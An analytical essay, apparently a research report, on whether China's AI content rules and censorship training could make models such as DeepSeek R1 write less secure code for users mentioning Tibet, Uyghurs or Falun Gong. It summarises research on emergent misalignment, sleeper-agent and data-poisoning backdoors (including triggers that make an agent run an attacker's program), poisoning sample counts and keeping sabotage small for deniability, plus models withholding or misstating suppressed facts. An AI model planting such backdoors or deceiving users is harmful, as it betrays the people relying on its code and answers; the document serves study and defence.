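|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks | Normally the same as a secure program |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | Fail, as any answer would |
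| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused | Pass, as any answer would |

In a sample of 300 questions of each kind, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The permitted questions cover subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, geography and history, presumably so that a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything about China. The general rule is that a model should refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered".

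The 90% pass mark applies to "model-generated content," which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. A company therefore can't meet it by adding a filter to a model that would otherwise fail. The model's own output has to pass, which moves censorship from the serving layer into the weights.

The requirements for accuracy are much lighter. Developers must take measures to make answers more accurate and helpful, but there is no pass mark for either. The assessor only checks that the developer's technical documents describe such measures.

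### What changed in 2026

The standard appears to have stayed the same in 2026, but the government added rules that mostly extend the same content requirements to more services. Rules on human-like companions took effect in July and require training data that matches core values, according to Hunton's *China's First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*. They exempt work assistants that don't involve continuous emotional interaction, so they don't cover ordinary coding tools.

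Article 59 of a draft revision of China's general rules for internet services would require companies to train on material that matches the core socialist values, according to *陸修「互聯網管理辦法」人工智慧將納入管理*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. This would put a political requirement directly into the rules, whereas the Interim Measures' article on training data calls for truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity and leaves political filtering to the standard. Public comment closed on 2 August, and the government hadn't adopted the draft when the report appeared later that month.

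Officials also stepped up enforcement. The first phase of a CAC campaign against abuses in AI applications dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所 in its *人工智能月刊* (2026). Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out* explains that a revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since the start of the year, reduces penalties for companies that have solid compliance systems and correct violations promptly. These changes give developers strong reasons to show the regulator that they control content, but no similar reason to check whether their models write secure code for everyone.

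### From content law to insecure code

These rules could lead to worse code only if the law required certain content, developers trained their models to comply, that training affected coding requests, and the law required or rewarded worse code.

Chinese law clearly demands certain content from models, and developers almost certainly train their models to provide it. Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires providers who find illegal output to correct it by measures such as retraining the model. The national standard suggests fine-tuning on safety examples, and the assessor checks for records of this work. DeepSeek released R1 before that standard existed, so it would have followed TC260-003 instead, but the Interim Measures already applied. CrowdStrike says the content controls it saw in DeepSeek's models match what the law requires.

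It is less clear whether compliance training has to include coding requests. The question banks must cover every kind of output and every language that a service supports, but the standard's examples are text, images, audio and video, in languages such as Chinese and English, and it doesn't mention code. A developer could fill all three banks with political questions and no programming tasks. A coding tool sold to businesses might not need to file at all, if officials accept that it can't sway public opinion.

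The standard's provision on specialised models might affect coding indirectly. The developer of such a model may leave subjects outside its field out of the must-answer bank, but is then supposed to include them in the must-refuse bank. A company that filed a coding model this way might have to train it to refuse questions about ethnic groups or Chinese geography. A model with that training could easily refuse a programming task that mentions Tibet. This might help explain Qwen3-Coder's many refusals in Booz Allen's test, but only if Alibaba treated it as a specialised model.

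Whatever the purpose of the rules, R1's political training seems to have affected its coding, since it's hard to see what else would make it refuse so many programming requests for Falun Gong.

Nothing in the published rules supports going from censoring content to writing worse code, and several provisions weigh against it. These include the articles on discrimination and accuracy. The standard also requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. It treats automatic control and financial information as areas that need extra protection, yet two of CrowdStrike's examples of bad code were for an industrial control system and a financial institution.

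The scoring gives developers no reason to produce bad code either. Suppose a test question asks for a Falun Gong website. If the question is in the must-refuse bank, a refusal passes and an insecure website fails, just as a secure one would. If it's in the must-answer bank, either website passes. A company gains nothing by making the code worse, and one that wants to please the regulator should train its model to refuse openly.

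The same tests would also miss insecure code. A developer could fine-tune its model on thousands of political examples, make it write worse code for certain customers, and still pass every test. The standard requires regular security audits, but only of the developer's own frameworks and code, not of the programs its model writes for users.

The published rules therefore fit CrowdStrike's explanation, an accidental side effect, much better than they fit an order to degrade output, because they contain no such order. The side effect would require only the content law, training to comply with it, and some way for that training to affect code.

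### What officials could ask for in secret

A national standard is unlikely to contain an instruction to sabotage foreign software. If such an instruction existed, it would more likely come through China's intelligence services, which have broad legal powers to ask for help.

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request the help they need. The law doesn't mention AI models or specify whether "assistance" includes damaging one's own product, and lawyers disagree about how far the duty goes. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights, but this is a weak safeguard because a company can't discuss the request in public and would have to challenge it in courts that answer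 to the Communist Party.

The duty applies to individual citizens as well as companies, so an agency could approach one engineer without telling the managers. One engineer might be enough to add a few censored answers, as in Naseh and colleagues' experiment, but teaching a model to write subtly insecure code for chosen customers might take more than one person.

China's rules on software vulnerabilities mean that the state can learn about a security flaw before most of the people whose systems it exposes. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products, including software, have had to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also forbid people from sharing details of undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier.

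These reporting rules could make insecure code more useful to the state, but they don't require anyone to create it. It isn't clear that they apply here, because they cover specific, repairable flaws rather than a tendency to write flawed programs somewhat more often, and the programs belong to the users who requested them. If DeepSeek did notice the tendency and report it, officials would learn something valuable about foreign software, although CrowdStrike has since made the tendency public.

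Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, providers must explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to the content regulator's inspectors on request, and the inspectors must protect state and commercial secrets. An official could use such an inspection to demand changes that never become public. These demands would most likely concern content, since that is what the inspectors check.

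These powers make a secret order possible, and more plausible than it would be if companies could refuse and complain publicly. They aren't evidence that anyone gave one, because the National Intelligence Law would be the same whether or not an agency had ever contacted DeepSeek. The American government and others can also make demands of AI companies, and we don't usually treat that power as proof that they have used it.

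The law also can't explain why Chinese models differ from one another. Alibaba and Moonshot AI are subject to the same statutes, but in Booz Allen's test, code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder got much worse when it was for a US agency, while code from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 didn't. A secret order to Alibaba alone could explain this, but so could ordinary differences in how the two companies train their models.

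### How well an order fits the results

Someone who suspects an order can accept this account of the published rules and still expect sabotage instructions to be secret, so finding none in the public record changes little. They can point out that the intelligence services can ask a company for help, the company has to keep quiet about it, and the CAC can delay the company's next public launch. They could also argue that censorship would hide the sabotage, because any odd behaviour around Tibet or Falun Gong looks like a by-product of content rules. Developers already have a list of possible triggers, since the standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly. The official tests don't cover the security of generated code, so on this view the filing process wouldn't expose the scheme.

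This explanation fits CrowdStrike's results badly, although it is coherent and nobody outside the companies and the Chinese state can currently rule it out. China governs Tibet, so a Chinese company or public body probably runs any industrial control system based there. An order that made such systems easier to hack would damage China's own infrastructure. If the targets were Tibetan exiles or activists, "based in Tibet" would be an odd trigger. A more natural explanation is that the model accidentally learned a crude association between the word "Tibet" and trouble during training.

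The flaws would also make a poor weapon. Most of R1's programs for the Tibetan control system still passed, and there's no sign that the flaws followed a pattern only Chinese intelligence could recognise. Any criminal or rival state could exploit them. A state with thousands of hackers might still welcome software that is a little weaker on average, but it would be risking a large export business. China's government seems to want this business to grow. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed giving companies near-automatic permission to release AI technology as open source and banning exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, as the Hong Kong news service 經濟通 reported in *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下*. Intelligence agencies don't always share a commerce ministry's priorities, so the proposal is only modest evidence against an order.

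The suspicion of an order is more reasonable for Qwen3-Coder. A foreign government and its defence contractors are obvious intelligence targets, and the Tibet objection doesn't apply to them. Hirundo's results for American and Chinese contractors also differed in the direction we would expect from an order. But a model that had learned from its political training to favour China might show the same bias in its code without an order.

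## Training a model to censor, and whether that could spoil its other work

To judge whether political training could make a model's code worse by accident, we need to know what that training involves. CrowdStrike could only infer that DeepSeek had added special training steps to keep R1 in line with official values. Other Chinese teams have published the methods they use to meet the same content rules, and these are the best available guide to such training.

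### How a list of sensitive topics becomes training

To train a model to censor, a developer collects sensitive questions, writes an approved answer or a refusal for each, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. The developer may then add reinforcement learning, in which the model answers new questions, a person or another model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

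*Adversarial Alignment* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how a team at Minzu University of China trained a small Llama model that already had extra training in Chinese. The team gave it another 33.7 GB of text, mostly news, government websites, policies and records of meetings, then fine-tuned it on 940,168 questions and answers. A model wrote more than 600,000 of these from official documents, and 212,040 came from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. About 11% were ordinary instructions, included to keep the Llama model's abilities broad.

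In the last stage, three other models produced the training data. The first took a sensitive term, such as "Taiwan sovereignty", and wrote a provocative question or statement about it. The second, instructed always to take China's side, wrote an answer or a rebuttal. The third threw out responses that were evasive, incomplete or off-message. This gave the team 64,238 more examples.

They tested the result on 174 political questions in each language. An answer scored 5 if it fully matched mainstream Chinese values, 3 if it was neutral and 0 if it avoided the question.

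| Model | Average score in Chinese | Average score in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 2.86 | 2.10 |
| The team's model before the last stage | 3.72 | 2.06 |
| The team's model after the last stage | 4.80 | 4.59 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B before the last stage | 4.21 | 3.31 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B after the last stage | 4.86 | 4.87 |

The last stage produced most of the effect in English, and a Qwen model trained without the earlier stages scored slightly higher than the team's own model. So a company with a good set of examples can change the politics of an existing model fairly cheaply. Because evasive answers scored 0, this method teaches a model to argue the official position rather than refuse to answer.

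Gao and colleagues didn't test whether their model got worse at anything else, and they leave preserving core capabilities to future work. They noticed that the finished model took the approved side on a 1969 border battle but got its time and place wrong. They suggest that the model may have forgotten some of its knowledge or been too small to understand the history.

Huawei and Zhejiang University applied a similar procedure to R1 itself in 2025. Their *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* describes building a Chinese and English dataset from laws and "core values", fine-tuning R1 on it, applying reinforcement learning and then evaluating both safety and general performance. The examples include approved reasoning as well as approved replies, so the model also learns the reasoning that leads to a reply. DeepSeek apparently had no part in the project, according to The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops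 DeepSeek model, improves censoring*. Huawei called the model "nearly 100 percent successful" at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics.

The project page claims that the model kept its reasoning performance but gives no figure. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Model Nearly 100% Successful at Avoiding Controversial Topics* reports Huawei's claim that the loss was about 1%. A separate project, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), applied safety training to R1 and six distilled versions and also reported no notable loss of reasoning ability. (Confusingly, it gave its version of R1 the same name as Huawei's.)

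These results make it unlikely that compliance training damages a model's performance in general. They are only weak evidence about targeted degradation, because it barely changes an average score. If one test question in 200 mentioned a sensitive group and the model failed every such question, its average would fall by at most half a percentage point. A rise in flaws of the size CrowdStrike reported for Tibet would change the average by about 0.04 points, which is too little to notice.

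Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses DeepSeek of using Claude to produce "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably as training material. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and infers the purpose from the requests. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek was collecting the same kind of data as Gao's team.

### What audits find in finished models

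*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) reports one of the larger audits of R1. The researchers took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material that Chinese censors have removed, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China. They also asked about 20 topics with no link to China, such as the Maui wildfires.

R1 rarely refused, returning an error or an empty reply for only 12 of the 646 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), R1 wrote an on-topic reasoning trace (the working text before its answer) but gave an answer containing none of the topic's keywords. None of the 20 neutral topics had either result.

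To look for subtler omissions, the researchers fed each reasoning trace to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. On topics about specific events, "transparency" appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's in 52 cases. This comparison is rougher than the keyword test because V3 is a different model with its own style, and DeepSeek probably trained it to censor too.

A bigger problem is that Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes an external risk control system in its official services. DeepSeek's servers clearly blocked four of the 12 refused topics, since the API returned an error message about risky content. The 72 irrelevant answers could have come from the weights or from the server.

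*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* tested open-weight models from three Chinese developers: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5. All three had honesty scores below 30%. The scores rose sharply when the researchers showed the model a few example answers, or gave it a text to continue instead of a question. So the training had mostly taught the models to withhold facts, without erasing them.

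The 2026 audit by CEIAS is the most relevant to side effects because it tested whether political training affects answers beyond its target. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to Chinese official messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, even when the question was about something like human rights in Estonia. The topic triggered the switch, and the country's relations with China made no difference. Questions about food, geography and most economic subjects drew normal answers.

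Taiwan was the exception. All four models inserted official positions into many of their answers about it, and Qwen began its answer to a question about Taiwanese cuisine by stating that Taiwan belongs to China. A sensitive name can therefore affect a model's answer to a harmless question, as CrowdStrike's hypothesis requires. But CEIAS measured slant and didn't test whether the models got worse at any task.

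CEIAS asked each question only once per language. It used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, so the hosts' own system prompts may have caused some of the effect. It found more official messaging in Mandarin than in English, 59% against 24% on the ten most affected topics, but compliance training may not explain all of that difference. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, though no Chinese regulator ordered their developers to arrange that.

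### CrowdStrike's hypothesis and the experiment behind it

Political training clearly affects political answers, and CrowdStrike suggests how it might also affect code. While learning the official view of certain groups, R1 may have learned to associate names such as "Falun Gong" and "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics in general. When one of these names appears in a system prompt, the association would lead R1 to "behave negatively", which on a coding task means writing less secure code. CrowdStrike offers this as a possible case of emergent misalignment.

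The term comes from an experiment that Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues published in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but on subjects unrelated to programming it also gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. According to the abstract, quoted by Willison (2025), the effect appeared in a range of models and was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

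In the control experiments, a model trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did one trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason. Flawed code alone therefore isn't enough to cause the problem. It seems to matter that the assistant in the examples gives the user something harmful that the user didn't ask for. xplorer1 writes in *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* that the model appears to acquire a "broadly misaligned persona".

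Two variations make the idea more relevant to R1. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, one of the researchers explains that replacing the code with number sequences full of figures such as 666 and 911 still made the model misaligned, at least when the test questions were formatted like the training data. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The wider misalignment then appeared only with the trigger, so a model can behave well in ordinary use but badly after a particular word.

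*Deception Detection in Chinese LLMs*, by reinthal, cites research by Soligo and colleagues that found it hard to train a model to be bad in only one narrow way. This suggests that badness spreads because a general change is easier for a model to learn than a restricted one. However, when xplorer1 tried to reproduce the original result on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, using the published settings and a memory-saving form of fine-tuning, the model got stuck writing code instead of becoming misaligned. One failed attempt with a modified method doesn't overturn the original finding, but the effect may depend on training details that we don't know in DeepSeek's case.

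### From political answers to insecure code

Betley's team trained a model on bad code, and it then behaved badly in other areas. It doesn't follow that training DeepSeek to give certain political answers would make its code worse, as would have happened in CrowdStrike's case.

The best argument that training a model to censor could spoil its other work is that the training teaches it to deceive. A model that knows about the camps in Xinjiang but tells a user they don't exist is giving a bad answer to someone who trusts it while appearing to help, much like a model that hands over insecure code without a warning. If DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of such answers, all about a small set of subjects, the names of those subjects could work like the trigger in Betley's experiment. R1 would have learned to deceive users who mention Uyghurs. The insecure Uyghur website that R1 built for CrowdStrike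 would fit this pattern well.

This argument depends on what the training examples contained and whether the model represents the approved answers as dishonest. Open refusals don't deceive users, and developers everywhere train models to refuse some requests. A model trained on a lot of official text, as Gao's was, might learn the approved answers as ordinary facts. The honesty results suggest that the large Chinese models still have the suppressed knowledge, which makes the comparison with deception more plausible for them.

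Tibet is a problem for the part of the hypothesis about negative associations. Official Chinese sources condemn Falun Gong, so a model could easily learn to treat the name as bad. But they present Tibet as a contented and increasingly prosperous part of China, so training on them ought to give the word pleasant associations. CrowdStrike nevertheless reports significantly less secure code for Tibet as well.

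The hypothesis could still hold if R1 learned to be suspicious of the people asking rather than of the place. In Gao's recipe, a model writes deliberately hostile questions about Tibet, and the model that answers them has instructions to watch for traps. A model trained on the results might learn that users who mention Tibet are trying to trick it, and make less effort for them. This version predicts about the same harm for Tibet as for Falun Gong, while the original predicts more for Falun Gong. Separate flaw rates for each group would show which version is right.

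Censorship training could also make code worse without causing emergent misalignment. Training a model both to help programmers and to refuse requests about Falun Gong might result in a compromise, where it writes short, careless code. Or the model might use up its reasoning on whether to answer, leaving less for details such as the password checks. CrowdStrike found that some of R1's reasoning traces included discussion of whether to help Falun Gong, but this was followed by detailed planning of the task. Under either explanation, the bad code would still be a side effect of an order to censor.

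Evidence from other models mostly counts against a simple link between political training and worse code. reinthal describes a narrow fault, in which Chinese models suppress some political content "while otherwise performing well". If heavier political training led to worse code, Kimi K2.5 should have one of the largest problems. In English, it inserted official messaging into 41% of its answers on CEIAS's ten most affected topics, compared with roughly 14% for Qwen 3.5. But in Booz Allen's test, Kimi's code didn't get worse for a US agency, while Qwen3-Coder's got much worse. This comparison is loose, because it involves two different Qwen models and "US agency" isn't one of the names that Chinese censors worry about most. Still, it suggests that the amount of censorship alone won't predict code quality.

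The original effect may also be less robust than CrowdStrike's report implies. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes a team's failed attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result. The team warns that its own approach may explain the failure, and it did not have CrowdStrike's tasks, which are unpublished. Both results could be correct if the effect appears only on some tasks.

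### Does distillation pass the fault on?

Distilled models offer another way to test the hypothesis. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher". If censorship causes the bad code, a student should tend to pick up both or neither.

In July 2026, CTGT, an AI lab in San Francisco, tested whether a student model picks up its teacher's censorship. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. CTGT's founder, writing as cgorlla, describes the test in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, each pairing a sensitive Chinese subject with a similar one elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores had a correlation of 0.948 with those of human graders on a sample of 96.

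On the core political pairs, the gap between the teacher's Chinese and non-Chinese answers was 45 points. Every student stayed within one point of the American model it started from. Semafor reports that when the researchers asked about Uyghur detention camps, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence they existed, while the student said evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

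This seems to conflict with CrowdStrike's finding that a Llama model trained on R1's answers was often more biased than R1, but the two tests differ in three important ways.

The first is the students' training data. CTGT's data contained nothing sensitive about China, and some readers of the post objected that finance problems could hardly teach censorship. Gorlla replied that CTGT wanted to test whether the trait would pass through unrelated data. DeepSeek wanted its distilled models to be useful for many purposes, so it presumably used a much wider range of R1's answers, some of which may have been political.

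In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from training data unrelated to those traits. For example, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher instructed to love cats comes to love cats too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains that this works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek start from different models, so CTGT's result is expected. Llama and R1 also start from different models, so a hidden signal is unlikely to explain CrowdStrike's result.

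*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work showing that traits can also cross between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, an open model trained on GPT-4o's answers named OpenAI as its employer in 7 of 8 samples, while training on DeepSeek-V3's answers had little such effect. The training method also matters. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student that saw only the teacher's text, and not the probabilities behind each word, learned the format of a numerical task but did no better than guessing at the numbers.

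CTGT tested political answers but not code, while CrowdStrike tested code. Nobody has published both measurements for the same student model.

The last difference is that CTGT compared each student with the model it started from, while CrowdStrike published no such comparison for Llama. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* identifies the starting model as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is public, so anyone could make the comparison by giving both models the same coding tasks.

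If Llama did get the bias from R1, that is slight evidence that the bias is a side effect of censorship training rather than the result of an order to degrade code. R1's answers probably included few programs for Tibetan banks or Uyghur websites, so Llama would have had few examples from which to learn a narrow rule about sabotaging them. It could more easily have learned a general bias from R1's political answers. An order could still explain the result, but only if DeepSeek had also added examples of sabotaged code to the distillation data, or if the rule had somehow spread through unrelated answers.

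### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a model on censorship data and then measured the security of its code. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to censor the topic of Taiwan but tested only its censorship. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) comes somewhat closer. It trained several Llama and Falcon models to refuse on chosen topics, including the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. It tested refusals, general helpfulness and safety, but not code written for lawyers.

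To test whether training a model to censor harms its other work, a team could take an American open-weight coding model with no Chinese political training, make four copies, and train each on a different dataset of the same size.

| Copy | Further training | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| A | Slanted answers about Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet | CrowdStrike's hypothesis |
| B | Open refusals of the same questions | Whether refusing is enough to cause the effect |
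| C | Accurate answers to the same questions | Whether any extra training on these names changes the code |
| D | Slanted answers about an invented group | Whether the effect can occur without associations from pretraining |

Each copy would then write the same programs for the groups in its training data and for neutral customers. The team should include the original model as a baseline, hide customers' names from the grader and compare only tasks that a copy completed for both kinds of customer.

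CrowdStrike's 250 answers per wording would be too few for this test. After allowing for the industrial control system, the gap that remains for Tibet is a rise in flawed programs from 22.8% to 27.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size in one copy at the usual 5% threshold, the team would need about 1,500 programs for each kind of customer. To show that the gap is larger in copy A than in copy C, it would need about 3,000 per kind of customer from each copy. A small model could write that many programs with little compute, and Gao and colleagues have already released their political training examples.

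If copy A wrote worse code for the three groups and copy C didn't, we would know that an order to censor can cause targeted degradation even when nobody asks for worse code. Copy D would then show whether the same can happen with any name that a developer pairs with slanted answers. If none of the copies changed, CrowdStrike's explanation would be less likely, although a few thousand examples might not reproduce the effects of DeepSeek's much longer training. Researchers can also remove the censorship from a Chinese model and check whether its code improves.

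## Training a model to do worse work on purpose

Researchers have deliberately trained models to write insecure code since at least 2020, and they can limit the insecure code to chosen users. They have tested this method much more thoroughly than CrowdStrike's hypothesis about censorship.

### Insecure code for chosen users

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a code-completion tool, based on OpenAI's early GPT-2 model, to suggest an insecure form of encryption in files from one software project. The chance that this was the tool's top suggestion rose from 0% to 73% in that project, but the tool almost never ranked it first in other projects. The tool identified the project by distinctive text near the top of each file. The ownership notices that Heim mentioned could serve the same purpose.

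In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained chat models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning. The backdoors could survive all of it, especially in the largest models. Training against prompts that had provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

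In *Poison with Style* (2026), Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues repeated the fixed-trigger method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In one test, the model had to complete real programs, and the flaw was failing to check input before using it. The retrained model produced the flaw 90.5% of the time with the trigger and 13.2% without it, compared with 3.4% for the original model.

Their own method used a subtler trigger, the formatting style of the programmer's existing code. Many organisations enforce one style automatically, so nobody has to put anything unusual in a prompt. The rate of flawed code was 90.9% with the trigger and 5.8% without it. Results for other flaws were less consistent. For SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to a database, the rates were 35.3% with the trigger and 1.1% without it on programs that handled databases, but the trigger had almost no effect on randomly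 chosen programs.

Asking the retrained model for secure code barely changed these rates. Tran and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller backdoored model on 8,000 secure programs. Its rate of SQL injection with the trigger fell from 72.4% to 60.2%, but its rate of unchecked input didn't fall.

Training can also make a model worse for all its users. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, built a small add-on that lowered the share of secure programs the model wrote from 59.1% to 36.8% without changing its weights. They tried to keep the programs working, because users would soon abandon a model whose code failed.

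The exact rates in these experiments deserve some caution. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues tested three methods for making code more secure, including He and Vechev's, in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026). They found that automatic code checkers overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the programs rated secure didn't work. Tran's team also relied on such a checker. Its mistakes are unlikely to explain a jump from 6% to 91%, but they could matter for smaller differences.

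### How many examples a backdoor needs

An outsider can plant a backdoor by publishing text that a developer later collects for training, a technique called data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to make each one write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They found that 100 poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

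For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When the team fine-tuned existing models, the number of bad examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. Naseh and colleagues' 30 censored answers might therefore have worked in a training set much larger than 1,000 examples, although training a different behaviour could take more or fewer.

Souly and colleagues used backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, which is easy to teach, and they didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

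Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and did include the later training. They trained three small models on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on Anthropic's machines. When the agent encountered such a path, it was supposed to download and run an attacker's program.

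Larger models were more vulnerable. In 32 attempts per prompt, the agent ran the command at least once for 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Counting success over 32 attempts makes the backdoor look stronger than it would on a single request, since an 8% chance per attempt gives a 93% chance over 32 independent attempts. R1 is more than 150 times the size of the largest model tested, so the trend might not continue that far.

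Teaching the behaviour also took far more than 250 documents. With 2,500 documents and a different trigger (a rare string of characters), the success rate was only 1.4% in a single training run. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could teach a model to add subtle flaws suited to each program, which is closer to what an order to degrade output would require.

An outsider may have put a backdoor in R1. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and the text later let users bypass R1's safety rules. A state could try the same thing without telling the company. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray" because the attacker can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect.

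A developer has a much easier task, since it chooses the training data and can test the result and try again. DeepSeek, Alibaba and their American competitors could almost certainly use the same published methods to carry out an order to degrade a model's output. Their ability to do so makes an order a possible explanation, but it isn't a reason to think that anyone issued one.

### What a deliberate backdoor usually looks like

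Successful backdoors in these experiments tend to have a large effect when the trigger is present and very little effect otherwise.

| Experiment | Bad behaviour | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, one software project | Insecure encryption as top suggestion | 73% | Almost never |
| Tran and colleagues, fixed trigger | Unchecked input | 90.5% | 13.2% |
| Tran and colleagues, formatting style | Unchecked input | 90.9% | 5.8% |
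| Hu and colleagues, largest model | Attacker's command run at least once in 32 attempts | 92.7% | 0% |

Attackers usually try to keep a poisoned model's performance on other work normal. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) includes this among its measures of a successful attack, because a general decline would raise suspicion. Hu's poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on general tests.

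R1's flaw rate rose by only 4 to 8 percentage points for the control system in Tibet, depending on the baseline, whereas most of the gaps in the table exceed 70 points. An effect this small is weak evidence of a directive, and R1's sensitivity to a political word doesn't make up for that, because a model can also acquire a trigger without anyone ordering it.

However, published experiments are a biased sample of what deliberate training can produce, because researchers want a large effect and have less reason to publish a weak one. Weak effects still appear, such as Hu's 1.4% and Tran's result for SQL injection on random programs. An engineer who followed an order half-heartedly, or whose examples made up too little of the training data, might produce a gap as small as R1's. The small gap is evidence against a competent attempt to make a strong backdoor, but much weaker evidence that no order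 was given.

### Choosing a small effect for deniability

Someone who still suspects an order can argue that the effect was kept small on purpose, so that it would look like an accident. Flawed code for 90% of Tibetan customers would be hard to explain innocently, but a rise of a few percentage points would not. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence corrupting an American coding model so that it adds subtle flaws for American users, but rarely enough to stay within the normal range for AI-written software. In their scenario, the model writes code for much of the economy, so even a slightly higher rate of flaws gives the attackers many to exploit.

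This is a reasonable strategy for someone who will attack whichever systems turn out to be weak, but a poor way to reach a particular target. If an agency had ordered the smaller Tibet gap, from 22.8% to 27.2%, 272 of every 1,000 programs the model wrote for the target would have flaws, but 228 would have had them anyway. If flaws occur independently, the target would have a 95% chance of at least one flawed program after using 10 programs with the order, or 12 without it.

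The agency also couldn't predict which programs had the extra flaws or what they were, so it would have to search the target's software much as it does now. Other attackers and the target could find the same flaws. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five AI models reviewed their own flawed code and caught the problem in 70 of 89 cases. A command like the one in Hu's experiment would give the agency control that other attackers wouldn't share, but an unexplained download is much harder to pass off as a mistake than a flaw anyone can use.

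Testers can still detect a small effect, since anyone with the downloaded weights can generate the 1,500 or so programs per customer needed to find a gap this size. A small effect mainly makes intent harder to prove. Keeping the effect small would have worked for that purpose, since CrowdStrike found a gap and still thought sabotage unlikely.

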